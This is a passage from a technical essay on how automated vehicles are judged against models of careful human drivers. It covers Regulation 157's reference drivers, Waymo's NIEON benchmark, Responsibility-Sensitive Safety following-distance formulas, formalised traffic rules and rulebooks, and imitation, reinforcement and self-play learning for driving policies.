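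The difference also appears in a milder case, where the other car cuts in 70 metres ahead. The proactive score is about 0.53, and the Fuzzy Safety Model slows at about 2.1 metres per second squared. The fixed-delay driver stays at full speed until the gap is down to 20 metres, then avoids the crash by braking hard, which few passengers would call careful driving.

Averaged over many cut-ins, the two models are closer than the example suggests. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) simulated 3,620 of them, and the fixed-delay driver crashed in 538 and the Fuzzy Safety Model in 387. (The totals depend heavily on which gaps and speeds the testers chose.)

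Both models also use the same reaction time for every careful driver. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead uses a distribution of reaction times with a mean of 0.92 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.28. About 70% of these are slower than the 0.75 seconds in the Fuzzy Safety Model. If drivers in the worked example reacted to the first sideways movement and braked at once at 6 metres per second squared, the roughly 7% who took longer than about 1.4 seconds to react would crash. A conflict then has a probability of being prevented, and a regulator has to decide what share of careful drivers may crash before it stops counting as preventable.

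### Waymo's driver with eyes on the conflict

Waymo uses its own reference driver, called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". The modelled driver is sober and always watching the hazard. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), all at Waymo, acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that nobody drives like this, because all human drivers sometimes look away from the road.

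NIEON's model of the driver's response time is based on *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Reaction time is easy to measure in a laboratory, where a stimulus such as a light comes on at a definite moment. In traffic, it is often unclear when the stimulus begins. A car in the next lane may drift, signal, hesitate and then move over, and the measured reaction time is much longer if timing starts at the drift rather than at the move.

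In Engström and colleagues' model, a driver responds once enough evidence has built up to change their expectations. A driver who expects the neighbouring car to stay in its lane does not respond to a small drift, which fits that expectation, but the evidence against it grows as the drift continues. An abrupt swerve changes the expectation quickly, while a slow merge may take longer to register. The response time therefore depends on how the conflict develops, which the fixed-delay model leaves out.

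This model describes attention better, but it is harder to turn into a rule because someone has to determine what the driver expected and when events began to contradict it. Kusano and colleagues concede that parts of the model, or its application to some scenarios, need expert judgement. A regulator can check whether a car is 0.375 metres off centre more easily than when a driver would have been surprised.

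Waymo compares its software with NIEON before it removes the human from behind the wheel. The tests cover conflicts that another road user starts with a surprising action, such as running a red light. Most run in simulation, with real or synthetic sensor data, and leave out hardware failures. The software has to do at least as well as NIEON across groups of similar scenarios, but not in every variation, partly because NIEON has an unfair advantage. The simulation tries braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, then credits NIEON with the best result, whereas a person has to pick one without knowing how the others would have turned out.

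### The reconstructed fatal crashes

Waymo's main evidence that NIEON is a demanding benchmark comes from fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues (2022), also at Waymo, reconstructed real collisions from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with either NIEON or Waymo's software replacing the responder, the road user who had to react to somebody else's action. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and the software reduced it by 93%. The injury figures are higher because braking lowers the impact speed even when it doesn't prevent the crash.

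The percentages would fit, for example, a sample of 16 crashes in which NIEON avoided ten and Waymo's software avoided twelve. A lead of two crashes would be weak evidence that the software is better. Waymo also built the software, the benchmark and the simulation, so an independent team would need to repeat the comparison before a regulator could rely heavily on it.

The sample is also selective because it includes only conflicts in which someone died. It leaves out those in which a human responder reacted well enough to avoid a fatal crash. Software could do better than humans did in these fatal crashes and still fail in conflicts that most humans resolve without thinking.

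It is also unclear how far the 84% supports NIEON as a model of a *human*. Kusano and colleagues cite it as support for NIEON as a benchmark of high-quality driving, and it does suggest that the benchmark is not easy to meet. However, a modelled driver with no reaction time would presumably have prevented even more of the harm, but no human can react instantly. Showing that the benchmark is realistic requires comparing NIEON's responses with those of attentive people in the same conflicts.

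*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a newer paper from Waymo and Delft University of Technology, aims to cover human collision avoidance with a single model. Four of its authors worked for Waymo, which also partly funded the research at Delft.

### Testing the models on real near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues ran the most direct independent test of the Regulation 157 models, comparing both with real drivers in 38 near-crashes. Their data came from SHRP2, an American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove for up to three years with cameras and radar in their cars.

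The researchers began with 685 conflicts in which another vehicle changed lane or merged. A previous project had reviewed the first 209 usable near-crashes and kept 51, discarding cases at very low speeds and those in which the driver was distracted or escaped by steering. Poor video and other problems reduced these to 38. For each one, the researchers reconstructed the other car's path from the video. They then deleted the human driver's response, held the car at a constant speed from that point, and let each model drive instead. Without any response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

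The fixed-delay model responded in 34 of the events and was later than the human in 27 of them. Its median delay relative to the human was half a second. It crashed in three events where ordinary volunteers had avoided crashing. In all three, the other car moved sideways relatively fast, which is when waiting for a fixed position and then a fixed time is most dangerous. The model never braked in four events, and none of them ended in a crash.

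The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash. It braked before the human in 28 of the 38 events, and in five of them it braked more than two seconds earlier. Across all 38 events, it braked a median of 0.7 seconds before the human. In one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

Olleja and colleagues conclude that the fixed-delay model is neither competent nor careful, and that the Fuzzy Safety Model may be too careful. The first conclusion seems well supported, although three crashes is a small number. The human drivers were bound to have none, because a set of near-crashes by definition excludes anyone who crashed. But only three of the original 685 conflicts were crashes, so excluding them can't explain much of the difference. The drivers weren't an elite group either, since two-thirds were under 35.

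The case against the Fuzzy Safety Model is weaker. SHRP2's researchers found near-crashes largely by searching for violent manoeuvres such as hard braking. A driver who saw the other car edging over and eased off two seconds earlier would often have braked too gently to appear in the search. The sample therefore over-represents drivers who reacted late enough to need an emergency stop, and a careful driver should brake earlier than they did.

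Ordinary traffic provides better evidence of over-caution. Olleja and colleagues report that when Mattas and colleagues applied the models to drone recordings of German motorways, the Fuzzy Safety Model often reacted to cars that never crossed the lane marking. A person who braked every time a car in the next lane drifted slightly would endanger the traffic behind.

The model's developers can reasonably defend its needless light braking, because they designed it to classify dangerous conflicts, not to control a car in ordinary driving, and braking in a simulation inconveniences nobody. In their own validation against real traffic, it was the best of four models at separating preventable from unpreventable conflicts, and anticipation greatly reduced the number that counted as unpreventable.

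Early braking can still lead to the wrong verdict, though. Suppose a car drifts slightly towards the lane marking, straightens up, and two seconds later swerves across. The Fuzzy Safety Model may already have slowed in response to the drift, and so avoid a crash. A careful human would have had no reason to react to the drift and might crash. The regulation would then hold the automated car to a higher standard than a careful human. This error is less worrying than excusing a crash that people avoid, but it is still an error if the standard is supposed to be a careful human driver.

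Another weakness of the SHRP2 data is that the volunteers knew about the cameras. People may change how they drive when observed, so Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) prefer recordings that drivers don't know about. Their paper, *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, is about models that predict other drivers, not models used as legal benchmarks, but it shows that a model with parameters taken from human driving can still predict drivers poorly. A published model of this kind, which they rebuilt, chose the correct type of manoeuvre in only 40% of its predictions.

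Researchers are also trying to model how much drivers differ. The EU project BERTHA has developed models that represent a range of human driving behaviour, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026). Such models should help make simulated traffic realistic. To use one as a benchmark, someone still has to choose which simulated driver is careful and competent.

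### What happens before the conflict

All of these tests begin when the conflict starts or a few seconds before. The modelled driver starts with the automated car's speed and position, so the simulation shows whether an attentive human could have avoided a collision from that point, but not whether a careful human would have been at that speed and position.

Suppose the driver in the worked example had noticed a slow car closing on a lorry, guessed that it would pull out, and slowed from 25 to 22 metres per second before it did. With the same 22-metre gap, even the fixed-delay driver would have avoided the crash, with about 7 metres to spare. Slowing early by less than 7 mph changes the result more than switching from one of the regulation's drivers to the other.

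The school van is a harder case. Regulation 157's models were built for motorway traffic, not pedestrians, but the same method would give a perverse result here. At 30 mph, a driver in the fixed-delay model travels about 15.4 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the brakes begin to work. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead, the modelled driver hits her at full speed. The collision therefore counts as unpreventable, and an automated car that also passed the van at 30 mph is excused. A careful driver would have slowed down while approaching the van, but the simulation starts too late to include that choice.

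The Fuzzy Safety Model captures some of this care because it slows before an emergency, but only after the other vehicle has begun to move across. Waymo's tests have the same limit by design, since they cover responses to somebody else's surprising action. A good score against NIEON therefore cannot by itself show that the car drives carefully. Kusano and colleagues describe the tests as one of many methods that Waymo uses to judge readiness. The results also can't give a crash rate, because the tests don't weight the scenarios by how often they occur.

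An assessor could start the simulation earlier, say ten seconds before the child appears, and let the reference driver choose its own speed. The model would then need a rule for how fast a careful person passes a parked van when no hazard is visible. The driver models in Regulation 157 have no such rule. They can react to a vehicle moving over from the next lane, but not to the fact that a parked van is hiding the pavement.

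## Driving by explicit rules

The Regulation 157 models have no rule for how fast to pass a parked van, so an engineer who writes a driving policy for a real car has to supply one.

In a rule-based policy, engineers write the conditions, formulas or penalties that determine the car's decisions. The simplest kind is a list of conditions, such as "if the light is red and the car can stop before the line, stop". In another kind, the software generates several paths the car could take over the next few seconds, gives each one penalty points for passing close to people, braking hard or losing time, and picks the path with the fewest points. Holding 30 mph past the school van loses no time, so the software picks that path unless the engineers also wrote a penalty for speed where the view is blocked.

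### The Intelligent Driver Model

One formula is enough for passable driving in a single lane. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, presented the Intelligent Driver Model as a way to simulate jams on German motorways. It sets a car's acceleration at every moment:

- acceleration = *a*[1 − (*v*/*V*)⁴ − (*D*/*s*)²]
- *D* = *m* + *vT* + *vw*/(2√(*ab*))

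Here *v* is the car's speed, *V* the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *D* the gap the driver wants. *D* depends on the standstill gap *m*, the following time *T* and the closing speed *w*. The car's strongest acceleration is *a*, and its comfortable braking rate is *b*. On an empty road, *D*/*s* is close to zero and the car speeds up towards *V*. As the gap shrinks, the last term grows until the car brakes.

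Treiber and colleagues set *V* at 120 km/h, *T* at 1.6 seconds, *a* at 0.73 metres per second squared and *b* at 1.67 metres per second squared. With a standstill gap of 2 metres, a car following another at a steady 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) settles about 36 metres behind. If the car meets a stationary lorry 100 metres ahead at that speed, the desired gap rises to about 215 metres and the car brakes at about 2.7 metres per second squared.

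The formula covers only the vehicle ahead in the same lane. It has no term for a van at the kerb, so the car passes the school at whatever value of *V* the engineers chose.

The planner PDM-Closed builds on this formula. According to *LLM-Assist* (2024), it generates 15 candidate paths at each step by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions in the lane. It simulates each path and follows the one with the best score.

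Simple rule-based planners did surprisingly well for a while on nuPlan, a planning benchmark. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that the Intelligent Driver Model scored highest in closed-loop tests, where the planner's choices affect what happens next. But a similar model controlled the simulated traffic. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) gave the surrounding cars learned behaviour instead, the rule-based planners' scores fell and the learned planners' scores rose. *CaRL* (2025) reported the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, both in traffic that reacts to the car and in traffic that doesn't. PDM-Closed never changes lane, according to *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), so a planner can evidently do well on this benchmark without a basic driving skill.

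### A following distance with a proof

A high average score does not guarantee that an automated car will respond safely the next time a car ahead brakes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, sought such a guarantee in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

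RSS formalises five common-sense rules: the car must not hit someone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must treat right of way as something others give it, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise only that the car will never cause a crash, not that it will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it.

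The first rule leads to a formula for the minimum safe gap between two cars in one lane. It uses six quantities:

- *v*, the speed of the rear car;
- *u*, the speed of the front car;
- ρ, the rear car's response time;
- *a*, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- *b*, the least it will brake afterwards;
- *B*, the hardest the front car will brake.

In the worst case, the front car brakes at *B* and stops after *u*²/2*B*. The rear car spends its response time accelerating, so it covers *v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *a*ρ. It then brakes at only *b* and needs another (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* to stop. The gap has to cover the difference:

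*d* = *v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, and the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car can cover 10.4 metres and reach 21.5 metres per second before it brakes. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 43 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs only 38.5 metres to stop after the response time, and the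 safe distance falls to about 24 metres.

When the gap drops below *d*, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents a collision is by induction. A car that starts from a safe gap and responds properly gets through the first dangerous period without a collision, so it also enters the next one from a safe gap. With several cars nearby, the software calculates the limit that each one imposes and applies the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked version of the proof for following distances.

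The proof holds for both the 43-metre and 24-metre gaps, since they differ only in the assumption about the rear car's braking. But with cars 5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,500 cars an hour at the longer gap and 2,500 at the shorter. Britain's Highway Code recommends at least a two-second gap on faster roads, which is 40 metres at this speed. A shorter gap may be justified for a machine that reacts in half a second, but the driver in front will still see it as tailgating.

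Safety also depends on *B*, the hardest braking the rule assumes for the front car. If the rear car follows at 24 metres and the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, the rear car can hit it at about 17 mph without having broken any rule. A designer could raise *B* to be safe, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that with an infinite *B*, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still, and traffic couldn't flow. They conclude that regulators should set the values.

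The response time also affects the gap. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving software that runs partly outside the car, where a slow connection adds to the response time. An extra 0.2 seconds would lengthen the 24-metre gap by about 6.5 metres.

### Who decides what a car may assume

Standard 2846, from the engineering standards body IEEE (2022), lists which aspects of other road users' behaviour a safety model has to bound in a set of common situations. A car following another has to assume a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead will brake. A car driving alongside others needs limits on their sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. The standard has a similar list for hidden road users at junctions. Under the standard, behaviour is reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible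 and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

The standard requires a value for *B* but doesn't require it to be 8. The numbers are hard to choose. IEEE's review of research found pedestrian speeds ranging from an average of 1.5 metres per second on a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 when running, which is about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. A car programmed to assume that any pedestrian might run at 12.4 metres per second would have to drive very slowly past every bus stop.

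Regulators had set very few of the values when IEEE presented the standard. A German rule let a system assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, and with that value the distances in the worked example become 48 and 29 metres. A companion document, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, gives developers methods for choosing values. IEEE has since approved an amendment to the standard, 2846a-2025.

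The IEEE standard sets no pass mark for any situation. Its working group also puts perception errors outside its scope, so a car that misjudges a 20-metre gap as 30 metres could comply and still crash. Compliance shows that a developer considered the right assumptions, but an assessor still has to judge whether the values chosen for them are sensible.

### Traffic law in formal logic

Following distance is an easy case because it can be calculated with a formula from physics. Most traffic rules are written in words, and Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call them fuzzy and not well defined. They first study what each rule legally requires, then translate it into linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. They produced a set of rules for dual carriageways and tried it on a public dataset.

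Temporal logic adds words such as "globally", meaning at every moment of some period, and "eventually", meaning at least one moment. The speed limit becomes "globally, speed is below the limit". Linear temporal logic can't express how long something lasts, as *TR2MTL* (2024) notes, so a rule such as "wait three seconds" needs metric or signal temporal logic. Signal temporal logic also measures the margin by which a car satisfies or breaks a rule. In a 30 mph zone, a car doing 28 mph satisfies the rule by 2 mph, and one doing 33 mph breaks it by 3 mph.

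Researchers mostly do this translation by hand, one kind of road at a time, though *TR2MTL* uses language models to help. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites separate formalisations for interstates and intersections.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalises 19 driving rules. One of them is roughly "slow down for people". In its formal version, if the car is on course to come within a certain distance of a pedestrian or cyclist in the next few seconds, and is approaching faster than a certain speed, it must decelerate by a certain amount. Formalising the rule is useful because it shows that the rule needs thresholds for distance, time, speed and deceleration, but somebody still has to choose them.

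Small differences in how a rule is defined also matter. Chang and colleagues tried two versions of "stay on the correct side of the road", one for the whole car and one for its centre point. When they compared pairs of paths, switching versions reversed 69 preferences and changed which rule decided the comparison in 171 cases.

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a machine-readable version of the Highway Code. The developers found that the Code repeats some rules in different words, includes a few that don't apply to a machine, such as the one about tinted glasses, and implies a hierarchy that it never states. When two "should" rules conflict, their system leaves the choice to the car. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) suggests running formalised rules side by side to find the conflicts in advance.

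### Rulebooks

Driving rules can conflict when a vehicle has stopped in the lane on a road with a solid centre line. An automated car behind it can wait indefinitely, squeeze past, or cross the line. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving company, developed a method for such choices in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each possible path gets a violation score for each rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A *rulebook* ranks the rules by importance, though it can leave some pairs unranked. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a more important rule it violates less.

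They apply this to a blocked lane with four paths:

| Path | Blocked? | Crosses the line? | Too close to the obstacle? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: carry on in the lane | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| B: squeeze past in the lane | No | No | Yes | Second |
| C: cross the line | No | Yes | No | Third |
| D: cross it by a longer route | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Getting past ranks highest and length lowest, so A loses to all the others and C beats D. Choosing between B and C requires ranking the line against the clearance. If clearance matters more, the car crosses the line. Otherwise it squeezes past. In practice a rule against collisions would rank above all of these, and the car would wait for oncoming traffic.

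Many planners instead multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats this as the special case in which all rules have equal rank. With weights, a planner may pass closer to a cyclist if that saves enough time, which a strict ranking of clearance above travel time rules out.

But strict ranking has its own problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the top rule ranks paths by their probability of a crash. A path with a risk of nine in a million then ranks above one with a risk of ten in a million, however long the delay, and staying parked ranks above both. The designer has to decide how small a risk to treat as zero. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks* and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) both extend the method to uncertain outcomes, so this is an active research problem.

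The choice of ranking can also have bad results. In another example, Censi and colleagues give avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions that others cause, which they say captures the idea behind RSS. The car then hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle. With only those two rules, it would also hit a child who ran out rather than scrape an oncoming van, whereas a careful driver would scrape the van. The fifth rule of RSS doesn't settle this, because it requires the car to avoid a crash only if it can do so without causing another. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) makes a related criticism, that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a car helps somebody by departing from the proper response.

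The rulebook in *ScenicRules* avoids this by giving top priority to preventing collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whoever is at fault. Chang and colleagues compared it with human preferences between paths in 92 scenarios. It agreed with the majority about 81% of the time, nearly as often as the typical individual did (about 84%). It erred, for example, when several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The rulebook favoured swerving to restore the clearance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had chosen to come close.

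### Inspection and repair

After a crash, an engineer can see which rule determined the car's path and what number it used. If a clearance of one metre is too small, engineers can change it to 1.5 metres without retraining anything. They can also keep a base rulebook for all countries and add local rules, or give more weight to precautions when the brakes are worn.

However, a rule added to fix the car's behavior at roadworks might also change what it does at bus stops. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the bottom of the ranking preserves every earlier verdict, but they warn that adding one higher up can overturn earlier verdicts. A ranking can also be readable without showing why the rules are in that order. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that rulebooks need explicit documentation at design time. An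 inspector who sees clearance ranked above the solid-line rule will want to know who decided that, and on what legal basis.

Situations the rules don't cover are a more serious weakness. When the van driver waves traffic onto the pavement around a burst water main, a car with no rule for such gestures will probably sit in the road. Censi and colleagues partly address this with a rulebook that scores every path, so the car can take the least bad one even if all of them break some rule. But the scores depend only on the rules somebody thought to write.

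Chang and colleagues compared a rule-based planner with a learned one, scoring each from 0 (no rule broken) to 1 (all broken), with more weight on important rules. In common situations, the rule-based planner averaged about 0.13, slightly better than the learned one. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, it did worse, averaging 0.47 compared with 0.25 for the learned planner. This is weak evidence against rules in general, because the rule-based planner did little more than track a path it was given, and there were only 27 near-accident scenarios.

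### Too cautious to merge

Rule-based cars have a reputation for being timid, and the RSS formula shows how a rule can make them so. Suppose a car has to join a lane where everyone travels at 20 metres per second and keeps the 36-metre gap of the Intelligent Driver Model. At the 24-metre setting, the car needs a gap of 53 metres, made up of 24 in front, 24 behind and 5 for itself, even if the driver behind reacts as fast as a machine. No gap is that long, so the car waits at the end of the slip road while a queue forms behind it. A human driver would signal, edge over and expect somebody to slow down.

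Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated the complaint and made it a goal of RSS to permit agile driving. They reject as over-cautious any policy under which a car changes lane only if nobody else has to adjust. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as requiring a car to avoid aggressive driving but permitting it to drive assertively. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), a paper from outside Mobileye, also says that RSS provides safety while allowing traffic to flow normally.

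Whether the car can merge depends on how hard its designer assumes other cars will brake. If the assumed limit is 6 metres per second squared, the safe distance drops to about 16 metres and the merge needs a gap of about 36 metres, so the car just fits. But many cars can brake harder than that, and the safety proof doesn't cover cases where one does.

Another objection is that RSS classifies every moment as either safe or dangerous, while people brake by degrees. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* uses the Fuzzy Safety Model as its main reference partly for this reason, and keeps RSS as an additional check. Defenders can fairly answer that RSS sets a minimum, so a policy can still slow down earlier. RSS can also serve as a check on any planner, including a learned one.

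Researchers have also looked for ways to shorten the distances. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites work on safe swerves, which would let a car rely on steering as well as braking. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting other vehicles' movements, infers each vehicle's braking and acceleration limits from its recent movement to reduce excessive caution. This should produce more natural gaps in ordinary traffic, but a driver who has been braking gently can still brake at 8 metres per second squared if a dog runs into the road.

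## Driving policies learned from data

With a learned policy, the speed at which the car passes a parked van comes from training, so an engineer doesn't have to choose it. In the simplest case, the training data are recordings of what human drivers did.

### Imitation, step by step

In behavioural cloning, engineers train a neural network to predict a human driver's next movement. They cut recordings of human driving into millions of short scenes. For each scene, the network receives the situation at one moment and assigns a probability to every possible next movement. The training program penalises the network by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the movement the human made. If the human slowed down and the network had given slowing a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. At 0.9, it would be 0.11. The program adjusts the network slightly to reduce the penalty,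 then moves on to other scenes.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (*ChauffeurNet*, 2018) trained a network at Waymo on about 60 days of continuous driving. The network receives an overhead picture of an area 80 metres square, showing the lanes, speed limits, traffic lights and planned route. Boxes mark the other road users, and a trail of dots marks where the car has just been. The network outputs ten future positions at intervals of 0.2 seconds, and a separate controller turns them into steering and braking.

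"ChauffeurNet" reports that imitation alone was not enough, even with 30 million examples. On narrow streets, the car would get stuck behind a parked vehicle or hit it, even though there was room to pass.

### How small errors compound

In training, every scene comes from a human's drive, so the car is nearly always in a sensible position. Once the network drives, its last movement determines the next scene. If the car drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb, the scene differs slightly from the recorded ones, and the network's next movement is likely to be worse.

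Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the resulting penalty can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Suppose a drive consists of *H* decisions, the network departs from the human's choice with probability ε at each one, and every bad step adds a penalty of 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the bound: the expected extra penalty is at most about *H* or ε*H*², whichever is smaller.

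A car that makes ten decisions a second takes *H* = 100 steps in a ten-second drive. If it errs with probability ε = 0.001 at each step and recovers from each error at once, the expected number of bad steps is 0.1. If it never recovers from its first error, every step from that error onward is bad. The first error comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t* − 1) and makes *H* − *t* + 1 steps bad. Summed over the drive, this gives about 4.9 expected bad steps, or 49 times as many. A 20-second drive gives about 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the expected number of bad steps.

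This is a worst case. A car that drifts 5 centimetres will usually drift back, because the recordings contain many cars 5 centimetres off centre. The car has trouble in positions that human drivers seldom get into, such as halfway over a kerb.

One remedy is to let the network drive and have an expert supply the right action in each situation it reaches. Bansal and colleagues wanted to avoid putting human demonstrators in new situations, so they altered recorded drives instead. They shifted the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the human had ended up. They kept the altered paths even when some ran into other cars or off the road, and penalised any overlap between the car's predicted position and another road user or the area beyond the kerb. For a random half of the examples, they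 switched off the imitation penalty so that the new penalties had more influence.

In 20 simulated approaches to a bend from a bad starting position, the purely imitative version never recovered, while the final version always did. In 20 encounters with a parked car, the final version hit it 10% of the time and the earlier versions about half the time. But when the final version came up fast behind a slow car, it sometimes tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

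Bansal and colleagues also compared the versions on 10,000 recorded scenes in which the network predicted a path but did not drive. The purely imitative version came closer to the human's path than the final version, even though it drove much worse. Low prediction error on recordings is therefore poor evidence that a network drives well.

The team then put the final version in a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns. They offered videos as evidence but gave no crash rate, and they conceded that their network was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning.

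### The habits in the recordings

Imitation training penalises the network for departing from the recorded driver, whether that driver was careful or not. Suppose 60 out of 100 recorded drivers pass the school van at 30 mph and the other 40 slow to 20 mph. The total penalty is lowest when the network gives the two speeds probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The car still has to pick one. ChauffeurNet picks the most probable position at each step, and a policy that chose its speed the same way would pass the van at 30 mph every time. A habit of 60% of drivers would become the habit of every car in the fleet. (A network trained to output a single speed with the least squared error would choose 26 mph, which nobody drove.)

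The careful and competent standard excludes the speeding and short gaps found in ordinary traffic, so a developer might try to exclude them from the data too, either by using professional drivers or by discarding every recording in which the driver broke the speed limit or followed too closely. This work and the other Waymo work described below both used driving that the researchers call expert.

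Selecting careful driving for the training data helps, but as with written rules, somebody has to decide how short a gap is too short. Many lapses also have no clear threshold. A driver who passes the van at 28 mph is within the speed limit, so a filter would need a rule about blocked views to exclude her. And careful drivers rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it.

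### Adding a reward for safety

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a human example for each situation. The network drives in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each step, and learns to favour actions that lead to a higher total. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined this with behavioural cloning. The training maximises

expected total reward + λ × (average log-probability of the human's actions)

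where λ sets the weight on imitation. In familiar scenes, both terms guide the network. In scenes unlike the recordings, the imitation term has little to offer and the reward takes over.

The reward consists of two penalties, one for coming within a metre of another vehicle and one for coming within a metre of the road's edge. Each penalty grows as the car gets closer.

The researchers, most of them at Waymo, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. A classifier ranked the scenes by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash in them, and the researchers trained all the policies in the table on the hardest 10%. A failure is a scene in which the car hits something or leaves the road. Progress is the distance the car covered as a share of the distance the human driver covered.

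| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The paper's headline result, 38% fewer failures, compares failure rates of 2.6% and 4.2% on the hardest scenes. Across all scenes, the combined method did no better than imitation practised in the simulator, and the small gap between them is within the variation between training runs. The combined policy also covered less ground, which could mean it was careful or timid. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car went noticeably further without many more failures.

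Some of the failures are also artefacts of the simulator, in which the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined policy, 15 happened because the car had left the path the human driver took and a replayed vehicle drove into it, where a real driver might have braked.

The reward does not account for speed limits or penalise a car for following another at 5 metres on a fast road, so the policy's speed and following distance still depend on what the recorded drivers did. Adding rewards reduced crashes in hard scenes, but it would correct careless habits only if engineers wrote rewards for those too.

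### Self-play without human examples

A developer can also train a driving policy without any human driving data. In self-play, copies of one network control all the road users in a simulator and learn by interacting. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues did this at Apple on a very large scale with a simulator called GIGAFLOW, as described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025).

Each simulated world holds up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a map with up to 40 kilometres of lanes. They earn rewards for reaching their goals and keeping to their lanes, and receive penalties for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh movements. The simulator weights these rewards and penalties differently for each road user, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. Each has access to its own weights but not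 to the others', so the network has to learn to handle unpredictable road users.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight processors. The researchers estimate a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the full run under $8,000. Without training on any data from the benchmarks, the resulting policy beat the best specialised systems on three simulated benchmarks, two of them built from recordings of real traffic.

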